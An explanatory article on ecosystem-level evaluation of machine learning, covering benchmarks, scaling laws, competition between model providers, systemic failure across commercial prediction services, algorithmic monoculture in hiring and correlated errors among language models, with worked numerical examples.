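# Evaluating machine learning at the ecosystem level: how deployed models, users and creators affect one another

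## How a single model is scored and what that leaves out

A machine learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a person's listening history, into an output, such as a label, a reply or a recommendation. Developers usually evaluate each model alone, on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Ecosystem-level evaluation covers all the models deployed in one setting, together with the users, content creators, companies and automated agents that respond to them. It aims to measure what happens to people once all of these have affected one another, which a single model's score may not predict. Computer scientists have worked on the subject under that name since about 2023, and they borrow much of their theory from economics.

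### Test sets, accuracy and loss

Developers usually split their data in two, train the model on one part, and test it on the other, called the test set, to see how it handles new cases. Accuracy is the share of test cases it gets right. A test set that many developers share, usually with a public ranking, is a benchmark. One benchmark, MMLU, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Technology executives have recited MMLU results to shareholders. Benchmarks have become the dominant way of evaluating models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). They become less useful as models approach a perfect score. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and researchers consider it solved.

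Rankings of models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, mostly carry over to other datasets, according to the Max Planck Institute article, but the accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. A benchmark result is therefore better evidence that one model beats another than that a model will be right 90% of the time on other data. For language models, even the rankings have become less reliable, because these models train on large parts of the internet and evaluators cannot tell how much of the training material resembled the test.

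Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong. Loss is a more general measure, the average penalty per output over the test set. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the loss is the error rate. Language models give a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, and 0 for a probability of 1.

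### Bayes risk and scaling laws

When the input doesn't determine the answer, even the best possible model makes errors. The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach with the information available. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*. Suppose that 60% of people have the label 1 and 40% have the label 0, and that the model receives no information that distinguishes them. The best it can do is always answer 1, which is wrong for 40% of people, so the Bayes risk is 40%. Better information lowers the Bayes risk. Suppose the model can now sort the same people into two groups of equal size, and that 60% of the first group have the label 0 while 80% of the second have the label 1. The best predictor answers 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. It is wrong for 40%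 of the first group and 20% of the second, so the Bayes risk falls to 30%.

A scaling law describes how fast the loss falls as developers spend more on a model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C can be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, or compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training). A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to their experiments, and L∞ is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale.

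The systematic work on such curves for language models goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found exponents of about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95. At an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, if the curve held that far. Their formula had no constant term to set a minimum loss, though they wrote that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Later researchers added this constant. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives its usual interpretation as the entropy of natural text, which is the uncertainty about the next word that remains once all the preceding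 text is known. This is roughly the equivalent for text of the Bayes risk for labels.

A lower loss does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. As models scale, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes extending scaling laws from loss to tasks as "substantially noisier and less reliable", though it also cites controlled experiments in which task accuracy followed a simple power law in compute. Forecasts are getting better. The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained on the records of openly available models, predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for an older kind of formula. Such forecasts help connect loss to accuracy, but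 they don't measure what people get out of a model.

### Nobody responds

Suppose 100,000 people each ask one question of a model with 90% accuracy. Then 90,000 of them get a right answer, and a successor with 95% accuracy would help 5,000 more. This calculation makes three assumptions that are easy to miss: each person uses only this model, their questions come from the same population as the test set, and nobody changes their behavior because the model is available.

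Jagadeesan and colleagues criticize scaling laws because they typically describe one provider (a company that offers a model to users) as if it had no competitors. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a related criticism, that most benchmarking treats the people who rate outputs as measuring instruments with static preferences, whose job is to mark one response as better than another.

For some uses the assumption is harmless. A model that reads postcodes in a sorting office meets much the same handwriting tomorrow whatever it did today, and no letter can take its business elsewhere. A model open to the public is another matter, and at least four kinds of response can upset the sum:

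- Users switch between models. Someone who gets a poor answer from one search engine can open another. A user who picks the right model for each task can do better than one who commits to a single model, as Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, observe. The benefit then depends on the whole set of models on offer, and on how well the user picks.
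- Creators adapt. A creator is a person or firm that makes content which a recommender system may show, and creators who live by being shown have reason to make whatever the system favours. Jagadeesan (2025), in *Steering Machine Learning Ecosystems of Interacting Agents*, names clickbait as a familiar result.
- Training data shift. A model on a digital platform influences what people consume, and so changes the source of the data that developers will later collect, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Performativity in Machine Learning* explains. Performativity is the power of a prediction to change the outcome it predicts. A test set from before the launch may describe a population that no longer exists.
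- Other agents react. An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as placing an order or sending a message, and when it meets other agents its success depends on what they do. Hammond et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that such systems pose problems of their own, and they count among the causes commitment problems, which arise when agents cannot make promises that others can rely on.

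### Two providers and one choice

To reason about people and companies who respond to one another, researchers turn to game theory, and one small example is enough to introduce its terms. Two streaming services, A and B, have to decide what to play when a listener opens the app. Of all listeners, 60% want music and 40% want talk, and neither service can tell who wants which, so each makes one choice for everybody. Listeners then go to the service that plays what they want, and toss a coin if both do or neither does. (This is a two-provider version of the model that Jagadeesan and colleagues study, with their 60/40 split.)

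Market share is the fraction of users who choose a given provider. User welfare is the average benefit users get from the models they choose. In this example, a listener who gets the right thing counts as 1 and any other listener counts as 0. Social loss is the average error users experience with those models, so here it is one minus user welfare.

| A plays | B plays | Share of A | Share of B | User welfare |
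|---|---|---|---|---|
| music | music | 50% | 50% | 0.6 |
| music | talk | 60% | 40% | 1.0 |
| talk | music | 40% | 60% | 1.0 |
| talk | talk | 50% | 50% | 0.4 |

A provider's best response is the choice that gives it the largest share, taking the rival's choice as given. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which every participant is playing a best response, so none gains by changing its own choice alone. If both services play music, each has half the listeners. B would drop to 40% by moving to talk, so it stays, and the same goes for A. In every other row, at least one service does better by moving. A service alone on talk gains ten percentage points by switching to music, and if both play talk, either can take 60% by switching. Music on both services is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves 40% of listeners without anything they want.

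Test scores would not reveal this problem. Each service has an error rate of 40%, which is the Bayes risk, so neither can score any better. Serving everybody requires one company to run a model with an error rate of 60%, which would look like a mistake on any benchmark.

Real companies do not know their market this exactly, and they care about more than market share. Jagadeesan and colleagues call their model stylised. They defend the best-response assumption by arguing that companies can gradually approach a best response through A/B tests (trials of two versions on live users) or by collecting data on the groups that competitors serve badly.

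### Users who choose imperfectly

The example also assumes that listeners always find the service that suits them, which is generous. A common way to relax this is to let better models win more often without winning every time:

P(user picks model j) = exp(vⱼ / β) / [exp(v₁ / β) + … + exp(vₘ / β)]

Here vⱼ is the value of model j to the user, m is the number of models on offer, and β sets the amount of noise. The probability of picking a model is proportional to exp(vⱼ / β). If two models have values 1 and 0 and β = 1, the first gets a weight of e, about 2.72, and the second a weight of 1, so the user picks the better model with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%.

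When β is near zero, the user almost never errs. At β = 0.1, the better model wins more than 99.99% of the time. The values matter less as β grows, and the split is about 52 to 48 at β = 10 and approaches 50 to 50 beyond that. Only the ratio of value to noise affects the probabilities, so doubling every value and β together leaves them unchanged. Calling users "noisy" therefore means little until the scale for measuring value is fixed.

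Economists call this formula the logit model. Jagadeesan and colleagues replace value with the negative of the user's loss and write c for β. With two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each option's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, e raised to the power of its score. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies it to choices made by language models and adds a second kind of noise, in which the chooser, with some fixed probability, ignores the options and flips a fair coin. If that happens one time in five, the 73% above falls to 68%. When one option is far better than the other, logit noise almost disappears, but coin flips at that rate still produce the wrong choice one time in ten. The logit formula is therefore a good fit for a user who can't quite tell two models apart, but not for one who isn't paying attention.

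When listeners choose noisily, variety between the streaming services helps them less and can even hurt them. Suppose A plays music, B plays talk, and listeners choose with β = 1. Each listener finds the right service with probability 73%, so welfare is 0.73, down from 1 without noise but still above the 0.6 that two music services provide. B would hold about 45% of the market and would still gain by copying A. As β rises, the advantage of variety shrinks, and it disappears at a β of about 2.5. Above that, listeners pick the wrong service so often that they would be better off with two music services. Donahue and Raghavan start from the observation that choosing among models is often noisy, whether a user or an automatic router does it, and ask what a healthy marketplace of models looks like under those conditions.

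### Where the term comes from

The phrase "ecosystem-level analysis" comes from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), which defines it as the study of all the models deployed in a given context, in contrast to the usual study of single models. The paper's leading example is hiring, where a candidate's chance of finding work depends on the decisions of every firm she applied to, and one firm's algorithm has little effect by itself. Its basic tool is the failure matrix, a table of which models fail which people.

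Jagadeesan used the phrase more broadly in a Berkeley doctoral dissertation in May 2025. There the ecosystem includes people and companies as well as models, and Jagadeesan traces outcomes to the incentives of everyone involved and to how developers train the models. In a talk of the same title that April, Jagadeesan gave the example that training a model with more resources can make the ecosystem as a whole perform worse.

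Other researchers have since used the word "ecosystem" for different questions. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) examines redundancy, or whether a model does anything that the other models around it could not. A regulator might want to know this before approving a model, and a cloud company before switching one off. An auditor can establish redundancy or shared failure from the models' outputs alone, but a claim about incentives also requires either a theory of what people and companies want or an experiment on them.

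## Commercial prediction services that fail the same people

Suppose the same ten excellent candidates apply to three companies, and each company wrongly rejects two of them, an error rate of 20%. If all three companies reject the same two people, those two are left without a job. If each company rejects a different pair, six people lose one opportunity each, but all ten still have at least two companies that want them. Toups and colleagues use this example to show that error rates don't measure whether different companies fail the same people. They then measured how often real commercial services do so.

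### One row per person

The failure matrix has a row for every person (or every input, such as a photograph) and a column for every model. An entry is 1 if the model gets that person wrong and 0 if it gets them right. The average of a column is that model's error rate, which is what an ordinary test measures. A row shows how every model does on one person. A row of ones is a systemic failure, meaning that every available model gets that person wrong. Going from no working model to one usually matters far more to a person than going from one to two. For example, someone whose voice assistant can't understand her can solve the problem by switching brands only if at least one other brand's assistant understands her.

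The data come from HAPI, an earlier audit that ran commercial services on standard test sets every year from 2020 to 2022. The audit covered three tasks: deciding whether a review is positive or negative, naming the emotion on a face, and recognising a spoken command. It compared three competing services for each task, from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu, and used eleven test sets in all.

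One of these, DIGIT, consists of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits. Microsoft's service got 21.7% of them wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If the errors were independent, so that a mistake by one service said nothing about the others, all three would fail together on 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7% of recordings, or about 53. In fact they all failed on 12.9%, or about 258. The same multiplication for some of the other test sets gives:

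| Test set | Content | Error rate of the best service | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET | faces | 27.7% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| DIGIT | spoken digits | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| WAIMAI | food delivery reviews | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Systemic failure can't be more common than the best service's errors, and on three of these four sets it was about 60% as common. On those three, when the best service was wrong, both of the others were usually wrong too. On all eleven sets, Toups and colleagues found more systemic failure than independence predicts, and also more inputs that every service got right. They call such outcomes homogeneous. How bad the problem looks depends partly on whether the observed and independent rates are compared as a ratio or a difference. Systemic failure was over 20 times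 the independent rate on WAIMAI and less than six times on AFNET, but the gap in percentage points was more than twice as large on AFNET.

### What happens when one service improves

When prediction services became more accurate, they mostly corrected errors on inputs that at least one rival already got right, so few of the corrections helped the people whom every service failed. Toups and colleagues examined all the cases in which one service gained at least half a percentage point of accuracy within a year. Inputs that both rivals also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the service could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix.

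Amazon's review service is the most extreme case. Between 2020 and 2021 its error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points, a net gain of 303 reviews out of 12,000. But it made no net progress on the reviews that Baidu and Google both got wrong, because it corrected 78 of them and began to get 78 others wrong. The paper's introduction says that none of the 303 improvements were on such reviews, which is true only as a net figure. The 78 corrections were 11.6% of all those Amazon made, which implies that the update corrected about 670 reviews and introduced about 370 new errors.

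A company that uses only Amazon's service got the full 2.5-point improvement from the update, but a customer who could consult all three services and recognise a right answer gained nothing, because the number of reviews that all three got wrong did not change.

### Skin lesions and skin tone

Shared errors are more serious in medicine, where patients seek second opinions. Toups and colleagues applied the same method to 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. They compared two well-known models with two board-certified dermatologists. Both pairs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the doctors' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'.

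The researchers split the photographs by skin tone. On the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they failed together 1.5 points less often than if their errors were independent. The doctors showed no significant difference between skin tones on this measure. Earlier work on the same photographs had already found that both models and doctors were less accurate on dark skin. The new finding is that patients with dark skin also gain less from asking a second model. The study's two models, two doctors and few hundred photographs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result justifies looking at larger collections.

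### Hard inputs or shared defects?

An obvious objection is that some recordings are too noisy for anyone to make out the digit. Every service will fail on these recordings, so we learn nothing about the services from those failures.

The objection is numerically strong. Suppose three models each have an error rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, all three fail on 0.8% of inputs. Now suppose that a quarter of the inputs are hard, and that each model gets 70% of these wrong but only 3.3% of the rest. Each model's error rate is still 20%, and errors are still independent within each group of inputs, but all three models now fail on 8.6% of inputs, more than ten times as many.

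Toups and colleagues anticipated this and kept the independence baseline anyway. They argue that a measure of systemic failure has to allow for error rates, because otherwise any market full of poor models would look homogeneous, and that independence does this without assumptions about how the models are related. Correcting for difficulty would need such assumptions, because an input's difficulty depends on who or what is processing it. An accent that three speech services fail to recognize may be easy for a human listener to understand. A measure that discounted every input that is hard for the models would miss the failures it is meant to detect. They add that knowing a case was difficult does not help the person whom every model fails.

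They also tried an alternative baseline of the same form as the example above. A share α of inputs is hard, and each model's error rate is multiplied by 1 + Δ on those inputs and lowered on the rest to keep its average the same. They then searched for the values of α and Δ that best reproduced the observed outcomes. Typically, about a quarter of the inputs had to be hard for all three services, with error rates about 3.5 times the average. They call these values "quite extreme", but that seems subjective, since it isn't unusual for a quarter of a test set to account for most of the errors.

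Human judgments are more useful for testing whether ambiguous images explain the shared failures. Ten people had labelled each photograph in one of the face datasets, and the services failed together more often on faces about which people disagreed. But even on faces about which everyone agreed, the services failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The results for the skin photographs suggest the opposite. The two models' errors were almost exactly independent on the 356 photographs that both dermatologists got right, and the excess joint failures were concentrated among photographs that the dermatologists also found difficult.

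Difficulty therefore explains part of the overlap, but we can't tell from these data how much. The remedy depends on the cause. A garbled recording calls for a better microphone, but if three companies trained on the same collection of voices, a fourth company with other data could serve the people they miss. Shared training data, shared components and similar methods are all plausible causes, and competition can push providers towards the same choice, as it did with the two streaming services. Toups and colleagues could not test any of these explanations because the companies disclose very little about how they build their services.

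### When everyone buys the same algorithm

The extreme case of shared components is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop, and people usually fear a similar shock to a shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do damage without any shock, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

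In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells both firms the same one. All the rankings contain random errors, but the vendor's is more accurate than a recruiter's. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. If both use the vendor, the second firm to hire gets the vendor's second choice. If that firm used its own recruiter instead, the recruiter would rank the candidates independently, and a good candidate whom the vendor had underrated would have another chance.

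The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on either list must be better, on average, than the second choice on that list. Second, the firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

Now raise the vendor's accuracy gradually, starting at the recruiters' level:

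1. At equal accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the vendor prefers its own recruiter, by the first condition. If the vendor is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the vendor. Somewhere in between it doesn't care.
2. At that point, a firm does equally well with the vendor or with a recruiter, given that its rival uses the vendor. But a firm with a recruiter would do better if its rival used a recruiter too, by the second condition. So both firms would be better off if neither used the vendor.
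3. Make the vendor very slightly more accurate. Each firm now gains by buying the ranking whatever the other does, so both buy it, and both make worse hires on average than they did before the vendor existed.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average hire is worth 0.551 to each firm when all of them use the algorithm and 0.552 when none does. In another example, with three candidates, the loss is about 4%. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, the loss turns into a gain. The result also depends on the kind of noise. If each ranking comes from repeated choices by the logit formula, a second choice from the shared list is exactly as good as a choice from a fresh ranking, so monoculture makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market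 and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The theorem is best read as a counterexample to the idea that a more accurate algorithm must lead to better decisions once every firm uses it. It gives little reason to expect a disaster. It also concerns a different harm from systemic failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure welfare by the quality of the people the firms hire, so their measure doesn't include the harm to a candidate whom every firm rejects.

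### How alike are the errors of language models?

The services in the 2020–2022 audit are now old, and many companies would use a language model for the same tasks today. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. This partly avoids the problem of hard inputs, because a question's difficulty explains why both models fail but not why they choose the same wrong answer.

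When two models both missed an MMLU question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, across pairs drawn from 71 models. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. On a harder test, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of the questions they both missed, against about 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although nobody has publicly described a connection between them.

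Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure built on this formula:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. The simplest version of the measure, which compares only right and wrong, counts only agreement above that level. The version used in the study also checks whether the models favour the same wrong option, and how strongly. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. If this continues, people will meet fewer errors as models improve, but switching to another model will help with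 a smaller share of the errors that remain.

The question of difficulty comes back here in a subtler form, since some wrong answers are simply tempting. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much it matters. They borrowed a formula from educational testing, in which the chance that model j handles item i correctly is

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option is a hard item. The researchers fitted the formula to the data and measured the remaining correlation. On the MMLU data, most of it disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

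A second experiment shows why this result doesn't refute the earlier ones. The formula uses the models themselves to estimate which questions are hard. If all the models fail on the same questions, it labels those questions hard, and the results no longer show the shared defect. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed unrelated to one another, which is hard to believe. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. On the MMLU data, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to work. On a more varied collection of 451 models, some correlation remained, and it varied with who had built the models rather than with the subject of the questions, so they concluded that some monoculture is real.

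They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Someone therefore has to choose which agreement to treat as normal, and more data can't settle that choice. This strengthens Toups and colleagues' case for a simple baseline, but it also means that finding more agreement than independence predicts is only the first step in explaining it. The finding that better models make more similar mistakes is somewhat more secure. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend, though it may contribute to the overall level of similarity.

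Models' errors also overlap outside general-knowledge tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

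Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so by the strict definition systemic failure was only 1.6%. For questions like these, the definition overstates how many people are well served. A job applicant who gets one offer from fifteen employers can accept it, but someone with fifteen legal opinions doesn't know which one is correct, and if most of them make the same mistake, she will probably believe it.

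Users can apparently protect themselves a little by mixing models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with otherwise similar groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the others gave 15.4. Under stricter voting rules, there was no clear difference. Buying from different companies is not a reliable way to get this protection. In a fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

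### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides data on hiring, the setting where the theory began. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and pymetrics trains a model for each client to recognise people who play like the client's current staff. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because the average position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for anyone to read them all.

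Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. As a rough comparison, if every application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The observed figures also exceeded the paper's more careful baseline, which used the actual rejection rate of each position. One reason is that pymetrics stores the results of its games and reuses them for 330 days, so a person who plays badly once carries those scores into every application made in that time. In a few cases, two employers used the same model, so a rejection from one guaranteed a rejection from the other.

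Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections were almost exactly as independent as the baseline assumes. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from having one vendor screen everybody. But the economists had designed their invented applicants to be about equally attractive, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate will be rejected by many firms even if each judges separately. This is the problem of hard inputs again, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no outside measure of how good the applicants were.

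In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people don't apply to 495 jobs. If applicants chose at random among positions that other people's applications connected to their own, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would need ten if the models' decisions were independent.

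Kim and colleagues similarly had language models score real résumés for a set of simulated firms. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every firm was filling the same job, so some of these people may have been a poor fit for it.

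The researchers then let each firm fill exactly one post. A firm whose first choice goes elsewhere moves down its list, so about the same number of people find work however similar the lists are. When every firm used the same model, successful applicants ended up at firms they liked better because they had more offers to choose from. Extra applications also helped less. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if all firms shared a model. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model, even though recent models have more similar errors than a random selection, so accuracy helped them more than variety.

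Variety among models can also be a problem. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* describes the complaint that outcomes for people differ too much across many equally accurate models. Whether an applicant is accepted could then depend on which product a firm happened to buy.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also argues that, without empirical evidence, there is no reason to expect a mixture of algorithms to reduce unemployment by much. On this view, a shared algorithm mostly affects who gets the jobs, and the strongest objection to it is that the same people or groups might lose out every time. The pymetrics records can't settle the matter because they include the recommendations but not whom the employers hired.

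## Competing providers and users who choose

With two streaming services, both play music, and the 40% of listeners who want talk get nothing they like. If a third service joins and all three play music, each has a third of the listeners, so any one of them can gain listeners by switching to talk, which would win it 40%. Once one switches, every listener has a service that suits them. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that in markets of this kind, giving every provider better data can leave users worse off.

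In their model, each user has an input, which is everything the providers can see about that person, and a label, which is what the person needs. Each provider picks a predictor, a rule that gives one answer for each input. Providers try to win as many users as possible, and care about accuracy only where it helps them do that. Users choose as the listeners do, and break ties at random. Market shares always add up to one, so a provider can gain share only by taking it from rivals.

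### Better data, worse outcomes

Suppose first that the three services know nothing about their listeners, of whom 60% want music and 40% want talk. These are the possible outcomes:

| Services playing music | Services playing talk | Share of each music service | Share of each talk service | Social loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 33.3% | – | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 60% | 20% | 0 |
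| 0 | 3 | – | 33.3% | 0.6 |

Two music services and one talk service form an equilibrium. A music service's share of users would fall from 30% to 20% if it switched to talk, and the talk service's share would fall from 40% to 33.3% if it switched to music. In every other row, some service gains by switching, so this is the only equilibrium. Social loss at equilibrium is therefore zero, although the Bayes risk is 0.4.

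Now the data improve, and all three services can sort listeners into the two equal groups from the Bayes risk example: 60% of the first want talk, and 80% of the second want music. A service can treat the groups differently, so it makes a separate choice for each:

1. The first group is the original market with the labels swapped. Two services play talk, one plays music, and everybody in the group gets what they want.
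2. In the second group, a service that is alone in playing talk wins only 20% of listeners. It would have a third if it played music like the others, so all three play music.
3. The talk listeners in the second group now have nowhere to go. They are 20% of half the population, so social loss is 0.1.

The Bayes risk has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3, but social loss has risen from 0 to 0.1. Evaluating the services one at a time would miss this rise, because all three test error rates have fallen, two from 40% to 30% and the third from 60% to 40%.

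### The jump at 1/m

The same reasoning gives a formula for any number of providers, m, when there are two possible labels. Let α(x) be the share of people with input x who have the rarer label. This is the lowest error rate that a predictor can reach on those people, and its average over the population is the Bayes risk. If all the providers give the majority answer, each wins 1/m of these people. A provider that switches to the minority answer wins α(x) of them. It therefore switches if α(x) is above 1/m, and then everybody with input x can find a right answer. If α(x) is below 1/m, nobody switches, and the minority goes without. At equilibrium,

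social loss = average over x of { α(x) if α(x) < 1/m, and 0 if α(x) > 1/m }

In the example, the threshold 1/m is one third. Before the data improved, α was 0.4 for everybody, which is above the threshold, so the loss was zero. Afterwards, α was 0.4 for half the population and 0.2 for the other half. Only the second half contributes to the loss, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The formula has a jump. With three providers and a single kind of input, social loss is zero when α is 0.34 but 0.33 when α is 0.33, because the slight improvement in the data makes the minority too small to be worth serving. With ten providers, the jump comes at α = 0.1 and is only 0.1 high, so more competition makes the effect smaller and delays it until the data are better. Below the threshold, the loss shrinks as the data improve and reaches zero when they are perfect.

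The formula also implies that social loss can never exceed the Bayes risk, so users of competing providers are at least as well off as they would be with a single provider that had the same data and the best possible predictor. When the data improve, users lose variety that they had only because the data were poor.

Real populations contain many kinds of input, so improvements push people below the threshold a few at a time. Jagadeesan and colleagues simulated this in two ways, by making the data less noisy and by adding features (separate pieces of information about each person). In both simulations, social loss rose over part of the range while the Bayes risk fell.

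The result is less exact when there are more than two labels, such as music genres. If more than 1/m of the people with a given input want a particular genre, at least one provider will offer it. If very few want it, no provider will. In between, the theory gives only upper and lower limits.

### Two providers of unequal standing

Two equal providers never produce this effect. With two providers, 1/m is one half, and the rarer of two labels can't account for more than half of the people. Both providers therefore give the majority answer, and social loss always equals the Bayes risk.

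The effect returns if one provider has a better reputation. Suppose that when both providers suit a user equally well, 80% of users go to the larger one and 20% to the smaller. The smaller provider then gains by giving the minority answer whenever α is above 0.2. The larger one gains by copying it, since it wins 80% of users when the two are alike, and then the smaller one gains by moving away again. No fixed pair of choices is stable. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which means that each provider randomises in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. For a smaller provider with a share w of tied users, and α above w, the result simplifies to

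social loss = p(1 − p), where p = (α − w) / (1 − 2w)

Here p is the probability that the smaller provider gives the majority answer, and 1 − p is the probability that the larger one does. With w = 0.2 and α = 0.4, p is one third and social loss is 0.22. As α falls towards 0.2, the providers almost always give different answers and the loss approaches zero. Just below 0.2, the smaller provider switches to the majority answer, and the loss jumps to 0.2.

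This version is less robust than the one with many providers. Social loss fell steadily when Jagadeesan and colleagues reduced the noise or added features in a market with two unequal providers.

### Five networks and 50,000 photographs

So far, providers could pick any predictor and the populations were invented. Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and treated 50,000 of the images as users. They used five networks pretrained on ImageNet, each of which turned every photograph into a list of 512 to 4,096 numbers. All the providers in a market used the same network's numbers and could choose only a linear predictor, which multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. The providers took turns adjusting their weights to win more users, until their market shares stopped changing.

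The researchers did this for markets of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 providers. In one task, the predictors had to separate cats, dogs, deer and frogs from everything else. In the other, they had to name the class. In several cases, the network with the higher Bayes risk was better for users:

| Task | Providers | Lower Bayes risk | Lower social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
| Two classes | 5 and 8 | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
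| Ten classes | 3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
| Ten classes | 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 | VGG16 | ResNet18 |

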